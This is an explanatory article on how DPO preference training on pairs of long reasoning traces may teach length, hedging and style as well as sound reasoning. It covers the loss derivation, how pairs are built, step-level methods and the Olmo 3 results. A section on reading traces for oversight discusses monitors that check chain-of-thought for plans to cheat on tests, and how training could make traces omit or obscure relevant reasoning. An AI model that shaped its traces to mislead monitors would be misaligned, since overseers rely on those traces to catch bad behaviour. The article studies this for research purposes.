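# What preference training on pairs of long reasoning traces teaches about length and style

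## How models are trained on pairs of reasoning traces

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its work on a problem, such as one in mathematics or programming, before it answers. This written work is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. One way developers improve these traces is pairwise preference training. They take two complete traces for the same problem, label one "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjust the model so that the chosen trace becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

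The label marks which trace is preferred but not why. Two texts of several thousand words differ in many ways at once, and the model may learn any of these differences, including length, hedging and phrasing as well as the soundness of the steps.

### What a trace looks like

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that these traces follow a regular pattern. The model restates the goal, breaks the problem down and reaches a first answer, then reconsiders the problem, often many times, before settling on a final answer. Early passes tend to try a new approach, while later ones mostly re-examine previous reasoning, a habit the researchers call rumination. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often appear where the model changes direction.

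Here is an invented example in that manner, for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5:

> Okay, so I need the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100. Multiples of 3: there are 33. Multiples of 5: there are 20. That makes 53. Wait, 15 is in both lists, so I've counted it twice. Multiples of 15: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90, that's 6. So 53 − 6 = 47. Hmm, let me try a smaller case. Up to 15 I get 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, which is 7, and the formula gives 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Good. Alternatively, count the numbers divisible by neither: 100 × 2/3 × 4/5 is about 53, and 100 − 53 = 47. Okay, 47.

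That is roughly two hundred tokens. Real traces are mostly far longer, and they grow with the difficulty of the problem. In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) taught a small model to imitate long traces. Its output then averaged about 1,300 tokens on grade-school word problems, 5,600 on a harder mathematics set and 21,600 on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) asked three late-2026 models to prove that pairs of short programs compute the same thing. The median attempt ran from 60,800 to 114,000 tokens depending on the model, and the higher figure is about the length of a novel. Of the 600 attempts, 110 hit the limit of 131,072 tokens and five produced a valid proof.

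### The stages of training

Every such model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Developers who use all three later stages usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example traces, often written by a stronger model. They then do preference training on pairs of traces. The last stage is outcome reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded when its final answer is right.

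Many developers skip the middle stage, preference training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open reasoning model that went through all three stages, but reports that most recent similar projects have no preference training. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, with no direct training on pairs. The direct evidence about pairs of long traces therefore comes from relatively few models, and much else has to be inferred from results on short chat answers or reinforcement learning.

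A pairwise comparison and a right-or-wrong reward give the model quite different information. In the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The program does not score the trace, so an orderly derivation and a rambling one that reaches the right answer by luck both receive 1. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed, or all fail, no attempt differs from the average, so the group provides no training signal and the Olmo team drops it.

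A preference pair can consist of two correct traces or two wrong ones, so it can give the developer a signal on problems where a checker would score both traces the same. This also ties the signal less closely to correctness, because when both answers are right, something other than the answer has to separate the chosen trace from the rejected one. The model in training need not have written either trace, and in the standard version of preference training the developer assembles the whole dataset before training starts.

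### From a preference to a loss

The mathematics starts from a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

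where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being preferred, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes no probability, so comparisons alone cannot show whether either response is good. The reward is also a single number that doesn't separate soundness from style, so if the people comparing responses tend to prefer a tidy layout, $r$ will partly reflect layout.

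In the older way of using such comparisons, developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to predict $r$. They then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. DPO is now the most common form of pairwise preference training.

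The derivation is short. The problem of maximising reward under a drift penalty has an exact solution: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

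$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both members of a pair and cancels out of the gap. What is left, $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the *implicit reward*: a constant times the log of how much more probable the response has become since training began. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula, take the negative log of the probability it gives to the recorded preferences, and the result is the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes small:

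$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x).$$

In this expression, $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ is the chosen trace and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with weights $\theta$, writes exactly $y$ in response to $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. $\Delta_w$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen trace, and $\Delta_l$ is the same difference for the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference model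 during training, with a smaller $\beta$ allowing it to move further away.

Some numbers may help. Before the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both 0, and the predicted preference is 50%, for a loss of 0.69. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training then makes the chosen trace 148 times more probable and the rejected one 148 times less. The log of 148 is about 5, so $\Delta_w$ is 5, $\Delta_l$ is −5, and the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1. The predicted preference rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. A factor of 148 sounds drastic, but the probability of a trace is a product over thousands of tokens, and a minute change at each is enough. (In logs the product becomes a sum, to which a longer trace contributes more terms; *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes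 a variant for OLMo models that divides by length.)

Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen trace and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by a weight that grows as the implicit rewards favor the rejected trace more. A pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a gap of 2 gets a weight of 0.88, a pair with no gap, as at the start of training, gets 0.5, and a pair ranked in the right order by 2 gets 0.12. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it also shrinks when both traces become less probable, provided the log-probability of the rejected one falls faster.

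Preference training pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen trace, including filler such as "hmm", and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected trace, including the correct work before its mistake. *SteadyThought* (2026) makes this a central objection to training on whole traces, because a wrong response often opens with a long stretch of valid reasoning and rejecting all of it gives a noisy signal. Its method compares only continuations from a shared, promising thought. When two whole traces begin with identical words, the two pushes cancel exactly on those words, and training acts only on what follows. However, traces from two different models usually diverge within a sentence, so little of the text cancels.

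### Where the pairs come from

Developers build pairs of traces in four main ways. None of them isolates the quality of the reasoning.

If the problems have an answer key, a developer can sample several traces for each one and pair a trace that ends in the right answer, as chosen, with one that ends in a wrong answer, as rejected. *DiARC* (2026) applies DPO to correct and incorrect outputs in this way, for puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. But the two traces may also differ in length. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 performs best within a certain range of trace lengths for each problem, and that its accuracy drops substantially when traces run longer. If the wrong traces are the overlong ones, a model could lower its loss just by stopping sooner.

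Another way to build pairs needs no answer key. Two models respond to the same prompt, and the developer labels the stronger model's response as chosen without checking either. This relies on what Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) call delta learning in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the idea that the gap in quality within a pair can improve a model even when neither response is good in itself. The labels are noisy because the weaker model sometimes does better. Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 this way, choosing traces from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters over traces from one with 0.6 billion. The traces in these pairs also differ in the two models' writing habits. For example, the team filtered only the chosen traces for statements about which model was speaking, so such statements are much more likely to appear in the rejected traces.

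Length itself can be the criterion for choosing the preferred response. Yang and colleagues used long traces by DeepSeek-R1 as the chosen responses and short solutions by a small mathematics model as the rejected ones. The two reached the same answer in 8,080 pairs and different answers in another 2,000. The long traces also contained many more marker words, such as "wait" and "hmm". The pairs therefore favour hesitation as well as length, and in a fifth of them the answers differ too. A developer who wants brevity can reverse the labels, and the marker words would then be a sign of the rejected response.

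Finally, a person or a model can read the two responses and pick one. The original DPO pipeline used people, and many later datasets use a judge model. For Tülu 3, an earlier open model, GPT-4o scored responses from a pool of strong models, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. With this method, the chosen response also tends to be more polished. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) note in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that people often rate a well-formatted, eloquent answer above a more helpful one, and that GPT-4 as a judge strongly favours longer answers. Their data were chat replies and summaries averaging under 100 tokens, so it remains to be shown that judges treat a trace of 15,000 tokens the same way.

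A ranking can also use a narrower criterion than overall quality. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), the model writes a thought and then a response, and the ranking depends only on the quality of the response. Each thought is preferred or rejected along with its response, without being read. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled several traces per question, scored them with an automatic test of faithfulness, and paired the highest-scoring trace with the lowest-scoring one.

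Geng and colleagues tested how strongly an incidental difference between paired answers can affect a model. In their small experiment on chat answers, the pairs differed by design in the number of bold section headings. The model initially wrote 5.9 headings per answer. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, it wrote 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it wrote 6.1. The model must have followed the direction of the difference rather than copied the chosen answers, since those had fewer headings than it already produced. Two long reasoning traces differ in many such ways at once, so it is much harder to predict which differences the model will follow.

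### Reading traces for oversight

Traces help models get answers right, and they also let a monitor check for unwanted behaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. A monitor is a person or a model that reads the traces. Legibility is whether a reader can understand the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores each separately from 0 to 4, because a trace can have one without the other. A complete proof in a language the reader does not know has full coverage but no legibility, and a clear text can leave out the crucial calculation.

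Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what determined the answer. It is easy to confuse with monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict the model's behaviour from its traces. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain that faithfulness concerns the link between the trace and the model's internal computation, while monitorability concerns the link between the trace and the monitor's verdict. Evidence for one does not establish the other. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a monitor can fail because the trace omits relevant information, because the trace is hard to understand, or because the monitor misjudges a clear statement. Preference training changes what the model writes, so it could plausibly cause or fix the first two problems.

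Researchers disagree about what a model learns from comparisons of whole traces. Some think it learns appearance, because length, layout and stock phrases are easier to pick up from a pair than the validity of an argument. Others think it learns reasoning, because sound steps most reliably distinguish better traces from worse ones. A third group thinks it learns whatever the pair-builder made different between the two traces, whether that was the soundness of the steps, the number of tokens or how often the word "wait" appears.

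## The case that comparing whole traces rewards how they look

DPO training uses one label for each pair of traces, which may be perhaps ten thousand tokens each, and the label doesn't show which steps led to the preference. Training pushes up the probability of the whole chosen trace, so the model will tend to write more of whatever chosen traces have in common, useful or not. If graders also like length and polish, and readers can't tell which steps mattered, there is little reason to expect training to make the reasoning sounder.

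### One label for thousands of tokens

Suppose the chosen trace has one sound step and forty filler sentences such as "Okay, let me think about this again", each 15 tokens long. With β at 0.1, moving the predicted preference from 50% to 73% takes a gap of 10 in log-probability. If the rejected trace's probability stays fixed, the chosen trace's log-probability has to rise by 10. The loss falls by the same amount whether the model makes each of the 15 tokens in the sound step nearly twice as probable or makes each of the 600 filler tokens about 1.7% more probable.

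In practice training does some of both. The sound step is specific to one problem, but the filler appears in thousands of pairs, so the small updates favoring it add up to a general habit.

This argument has two limits. First, the rejected trace may contain filler too, and training makes that filler less likely. If both traces contain forty such sentences, the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel, but if the chosen trace has forty and the rejected one has ten, most of the upward push remains. The argument therefore needs filler to be more common in chosen traces. Second, a token that already has a probability of 0.99 cannot become 1.7% more probable, and most filler is predictable once it has begun. The room for change is mostly at the start of a sentence, where the model either carries on or gives its answer, so making filler more likely there makes traces longer.

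In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps matter. They cut a solution off after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it clearly shifted that proportion by more than 10 percentage points. In mathematics solutions by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its long-reasoning mode off, 1.8% of steps qualified, which is fewer than one in forty. The share was even lower with the mode on. A step that didn't qualify can still be logically necessary, because a step makes no difference on this measure if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway.

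### Whether labelling single steps helps

If the credit argument is right, a model should learn more from labels on single steps than from labels on whole traces. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) built a method on that prediction. DPO on whole solutions would make the correct steps before a mistake less likely, and the method avoids this. The team collected solutions with wrong final answers, and GPT-4 or a person found the first mistaken step in each. The model then retried from just before the mistake. The first step of a successful retry became the chosen step, and the mistaken step became the rejected one.

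One of their pairs comes from a problem that needs the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 to −2505 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step divides, finds a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to get 3. The chosen step is right, but it is also more than twice as long and contains the word "However". Comparing single steps therefore reduces the differences in appearance but doesn't remove them.

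With 5,000 training examples, DPO on whole solutions raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a standard test set, from 61.7% to 62.5%. Step-DPO raised it to 64.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before training, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. Both results are in the direction the argument implies. But the test has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the smaller model's result is weak evidence.

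Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, compared both methods with one of their own on four models. Accuracy on MATH, in per cent, was as follows:

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

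DPO on whole solutions hurt three of the models and left the fourth unchanged. The largest drop, from 53.9% to 20.0%, is poor evidence for the credit argument, because Lai and colleagues applied DPO to the same starting model and saw a slight gain. The two teams used different pairs. Xu and colleagues also report a β of 0.05 for their preference training, against 0.4 in the earlier work, and a smaller β lets the model drift further. So large a drop looks more like a training failure than a model learning style. Step-DPO's effect here is small, between −0.8 and +1.2 points.

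Full-Step-DPO does better, and the way it works matters for the argument. It keeps whole solutions but multiplies the push on each step by a weight. A scoring network rates every step with a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and in the chosen solution step $i$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}.$$

The sign of $\gamma$ flips in the rejected solution, so the worst-rated steps are pushed down hardest. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which redirects credit only mildly, since the best possible step gets only about 1.65 times the weight of the worst possible one. The weights in each solution also add up to one, whereas ordinary DPO gives every step a weight of one, so longer solutions no longer get a larger total push. Some of the method's lead may come from that change. On one model, though, accuracy was highest at an intermediate $\gamma$, which suggests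 that weighting steps by their ratings does contribute something.

The step ratings are more awkward for the credit argument because they came from final answers, without anyone labelling individual steps. The team sampled 32 solutions to each problem and marked every step in a solution as good if the solution's final answer was right and bad if it was wrong. The scoring network learned from those crude labels, presumably because sound steps appear more often in solutions that reach the right answer. Thousands of whole-solution labels therefore contain a good deal of information about steps, even though a single label cannot show which steps were sound. DPO also trains on thousands of pairs, so it could in principle extract the same information, though nothing in the loss makes it do so before it picks up easier features.

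Other step-level methods provide similar evidence. *GPO* (2025), which concentrates training on critical steps, beat plain DPO on all seven scores in its comparison, by one to seven points. *Step-Controlled DPO* creates rejected solutions that start going wrong at a specified step, and its qualitative analysis finds the resulting model effective at identifying errors. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that recent work on preferences has moved from full traces towards single steps.

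Step labels help, though usually by only one to three points. Lai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues worked with short step-by-step solutions, where the credit problem should be mild. It ought to be worse in a trace of several hundred steps, but they didn't test that. They measured accuracy, not the amount of filler. Their results support the claim that whole-solution labels are an inefficient way to teach reasoning, but don't show whether the wasted part of the signal trains style instead.

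### What graders favour

According to the credit argument, training will reinforce whatever the chosen traces have in common. We have good evidence about what that will be when a person or a judge model chooses, but nearly all of it comes from chat answers.

The classic study, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), examined the older method, which uses a separate reward model. It covered three datasets with answers averaging 45 to 236 tokens. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human preferences, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. The reward rose too, but only 2% of the gain remained when the team compared answers of similar length, grouped in bands of 20 tokens. The figure was 27% for a set of conversations and 53% for technical questions, where answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

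The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a longer target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, against 58% for the model trained on real preferences. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer answers than the length reward did, but those won only 48% of the time, so the judges were not just favoring length. Training for length seems to have also added some descriptive detail.

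In WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet the scores of the reward model trained on those preferences had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the team balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the winner, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model had learned little from that dataset besides length, which was the easiest feature to learn.

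Length and quality usually increase together in real answers, so later researchers rewrote answers to change one property at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made answers longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They then compared the choices of reward models and judge models with majority votes from three people. The models preferred the list version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Across the five properties, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

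Reward models and people disagreed least about lists, because people like lists too. They disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, in both cases more than 50% of the time. Judge models had a different weakness, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. The team then examined part of the reward models' training data and again found modest tilts. When only one answer used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time.

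In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) tried to remove length bias. They rewrote answers to change the length while keeping the content, and to change the content while keeping the length. They counted an original pair as biased if most of the changes in length alone reversed a model's choice. Of about 50,000 pairs, 47% were biased by this test. They had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so this isn't the rate for preference data in general.

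Retraining a reward model on the rewritten pairs had a large effect on the chat model trained against it. The chat model's answers were a little over half as long as with the original reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 19% to 37%. The reward model itself improved less than those results suggest. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance.

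The evidence suggests that graders penalize hedging rather than reward it as part of how a reasoning trace looks. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that the people who label preference data are biased against answers that express uncertainty. It also found that people relied on an answer 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 72% after "I'm fairly confident it's" and never after "I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's". Hedging differs from vagueness, which the reward models scored highly. A vague answer makes broad claims, often quite confidently, while a hedged one can be specific.

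Verbosity and hedging therefore need not rise together. If graders judge traces as they judge chat responses, training on their choices should make traces longer and less likely to include phrases like "I'm not sure". When a developer pairs long traces with short solutions, as Yang and colleagues did, the chosen side is both longer and more hesitant. Anyone who claims that comparisons reward appearance has to specify which features are rewarded, since that depends on who or what did the choosing.

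### What a reader can tell from a trace

A grader who wants to reward sound reasoning and ignore style has to tell which steps helped the model reach its answer. Du and colleagues show how hard this is with one solution to a competition geometry problem. The model writes that maybe it made an error in the problem setup and should check again. Later it writes that maybe its error is in the coordinate assignment for point A. The two sentences look alike, but the first made no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second led it to find a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

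The researchers asked judge models to rate the importance of every step from the text, then compared the ratings with their own measurements. Each judge's score reflected how well it ranked the few consequential steps above the many others. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect judge could not score 1, so the researchers also estimated the highest achievable score. The best judge without task-specific training reached about a ninth of it. Models trained for the task did much better on solutions with wrong answers, scoring 0.28 to 0.30, or about half of the achievable score. On solutions with right answers, they scored only 0.065 to 0.10, where the highest achievable score was 0.51 to 0.64.

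These readers had some success at finding where a solution went wrong but very little at finding what made one go right. That difference matters here because chosen traces are mostly correct. Their success with wrong solutions may also be partly because the deciding step is often the final statement of the answer, which is easy to spot.

Du and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B, with its long-reasoning mode on, on questions of moral judgement. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning one that affected the outcome. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but it agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time and only 15% of the responses contained a consequential step.

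None of this involved preference training, and most of the solutions were fairly short. A judge comparing two whole traces also has an easier job than one rating individual steps, since it can check the final answers or look for a blunder. In correct solutions, the steps in which the model expressed or managed uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential, so hesitation may be more than a matter of style.

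Graders may also react to elaborate reasoning in a way the simple version of the argument doesn't predict. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models act as overseers, accepting or rejecting restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one criterion, and the overseers always saw the customer review that revealed any problem. Only the account of how the assistant had reached its choice changed, from none, to a four-step summary, to a detailed walkthrough, to a walkthrough with an explicit claim to have verified the criterion in question.

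The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level, but the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with either walkthrough. One Qwen model's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less. When asked for reasons, the overseers often answered that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced the false rejections, but three of the five models still rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts grew. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because the longest version drew no more false rejections than the plain walkthrough.

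The study used accounts built from templates rather than real reasoning traces, and its overseers accepted or rejected one item at a time instead of choosing between two. In a pairwise comparison, the effect would cancel if the judge became equally suspicious of both traces, but a trace might lose if it alone kept announcing that it had checked everything. The study therefore supports the general claim that presentation can change a verdict while the answer and the evidence stay the same. Judges of chat answers liked padding, but overseers with evidence to check against marked down a show of diligence, so the more elaborate trace can't be assumed to benefit every time.

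### Pairs that nobody graded for appearance

The main objection is that many trace pairs are labeled without a grader. An answer key can separate right traces from wrong ones, and the Olmo team preferred a strong model's traces to a weak model's. A judge's preference for bullet points can't affect these datasets. Most of the evidence about graders therefore doesn't apply to them, which seriously weakens the case against them, because that evidence is the best measured part of the case.

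The credit argument still holds when the grader is unbiased, because it requires only that a feature be more common on one side of the pairs. A strong and a weak model differ in their writing habits, and an answer key can favour brevity by accident if wrong traces tend to run long. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, no grader had shown a preference for headings, but the model still followed the difference in headings within the pairs.

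Developers can partly check a set of trace pairs for this problem by counting. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for chat data, taking the pairs in which only one answer had a feature and recording how often that answer won. When only one answer used a list, for instance, it won 65.5% of the time. A developer can do the same for "wait", restatements of the problem, or length before training starts. If the split on a feature is even, the pairs do little to teach it directly. A lopsided split is harder to interpret because some features accompany better reasoning. For example, a trace that checks its work will usually be longer than one that doesn't. Counting also covers only the features that someone thought to look for.

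## The case that comparing whole traces teaches better reasoning

The main evidence for the view that comparing traces teaches reasoning is that preference training has improved models' scores on problems with checkable answers, in some cases when a weaker model wrote every trace in the data. The checker grades only the final answer, so a model that had learned only how good reasoning looks should not score much better.

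### Learning from a gap

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that for some naturally occurring pairs, preference training lifts the model above the level of the chosen response, even though imitating that response doesn't help and may do harm. This doesn't imply that every gap in quality will help.

In their first experiment, they took a public set of chat-style preference pairs and dropped every response from a model about as strong as a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, or stronger. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to imitate the remaining chosen responses, its average over eight tests fell from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same responses and the rejected responses paired with them raised it to 64.5.

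A rise of 0.6 is small, and perhaps any extra preference training would have produced it. The next experiment, which controlled for that, took 50,000 prompts and used the 8-billion-parameter model's own responses as the chosen ones and its 3-billion-parameter sibling's as the rejected ones. DPO raised the larger model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it to imitate its own responses lowered the average to 62.7. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2. The reversed run used the same text, so the direction of the preference seems to have mattered, though these differences are also around a point or less.

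The gains were much larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference training. Training it with DPO to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average on eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from far stronger models, gave 63.0. The chosen responses were not weak on every test, since the larger Qwen model scores 63.1 on MATH, where the Tülu model rose from 31.2 to 42.6. The evidence is cleaner on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where training on pairs from two Llama models that score 75.7 and 44.4 raised the Tülu model from 76.0 to 81.5.

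To test how the size of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Performance after training rose with the average gap in scores up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the Tülu model worse, even though the chosen responses were better than the rejected ones. Both used chosen responses from a 72-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than the Tülu model's own that training it to make them less likely taught it to avoid good behaviour.

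Training can also make a model worse at a task when the larger model in the pair is worse at it than the smaller one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 57.6 on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers, while the smaller Qwen model scores 71.1. After DPO on that pairing, the Tülu model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the official data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the gap between the Qwen models can explain only part of the fall.

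### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that the idea works in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier that sorts random points into two classes. The correct rule is a direction $\theta^*$ in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its own direction and $\theta^*$. Two teachers with directions $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ label the points, and the student learns to prefer the first teacher's labels to the second's. Averaged over the data, each training step moves the student in the direction

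$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

The better teacher is more closely aligned with $\theta^*$, so the difference between the two teachers has a component towards $\theta^*$, even if the student is already better than both. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. In a high-dimensional space, random errors are almost at right angles to the student's own errors, so they rarely make the student's errors worse, provided training stops in time. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs will improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

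In the same example, the student becomes more accurate even though most of its movement is unrelated to the correct direction. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a cosine of 0.59 with that direction, and 60% to a cosine of 0.31, so the student's step in the correct direction has a length of 0.28. The teachers' random errors, which are nearly at right angles to each other, add a sideways step of about 1.25, more than four times as long.

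The proof supports the claim that a gap between weak teachers can improve accuracy, but it doesn't rule out large changes in other respects. It also depends on the teachers' errors pointing in random directions. Two language models of different sizes may differ systematically, for example in how long their answers are, and a systematic difference doesn't average out as random errors do.

### Olmo 3's pairs of long traces

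The results so far come from chat-style answers and a toy classifier. Ettinger and colleagues applied the idea to long reasoning traces, with a much wider gap between the two models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which averages 83.2 on ten tests, wrote the chosen traces, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which averages 35.1, wrote the rejected ones. Ettinger and colleagues name SmolLM3, a small open model, as the one recent exception to the rule that reasoning models skip preference training. SmolLM3 went through SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. They also cite it as a precedent for pairing models of differing reasoning ability.

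The Olmo team compared imitation with preference training on a development version of their 7-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 70.3 on the ten tests after the main SFT stage. Further SFT on the chosen traces lowered all ten scores and brought the average down to 64.5. DPO, which trained the model to prefer those same traces over the weak model's, raised the average to 72.9.

Oddly, training the model to imitate one that scores 13 points higher made it worse. The team guesses that the chosen traces were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. That is plausible, because the main SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, and the team had checked the answers in many of them but not in the chosen traces. Further SFT may also have shifted the model away from the mathematics that several of the tests measure, since fewer than a tenth of the prompts in the preference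 data were mathematics problems.

SFT makes everything in the chosen trace more probable, including mistakes and the Qwen family's habits. DPO avoids much of this because it trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected traces. Habits that the two Qwen models share should roughly cancel, which leaves whatever the larger model does more often than the smaller one.

The final models trained on 150,000 pairs at the 7-billion size and 200,000 at the 32-billion size. Their scores before and after DPO were as follows:

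| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 55.7 | 57.6 |
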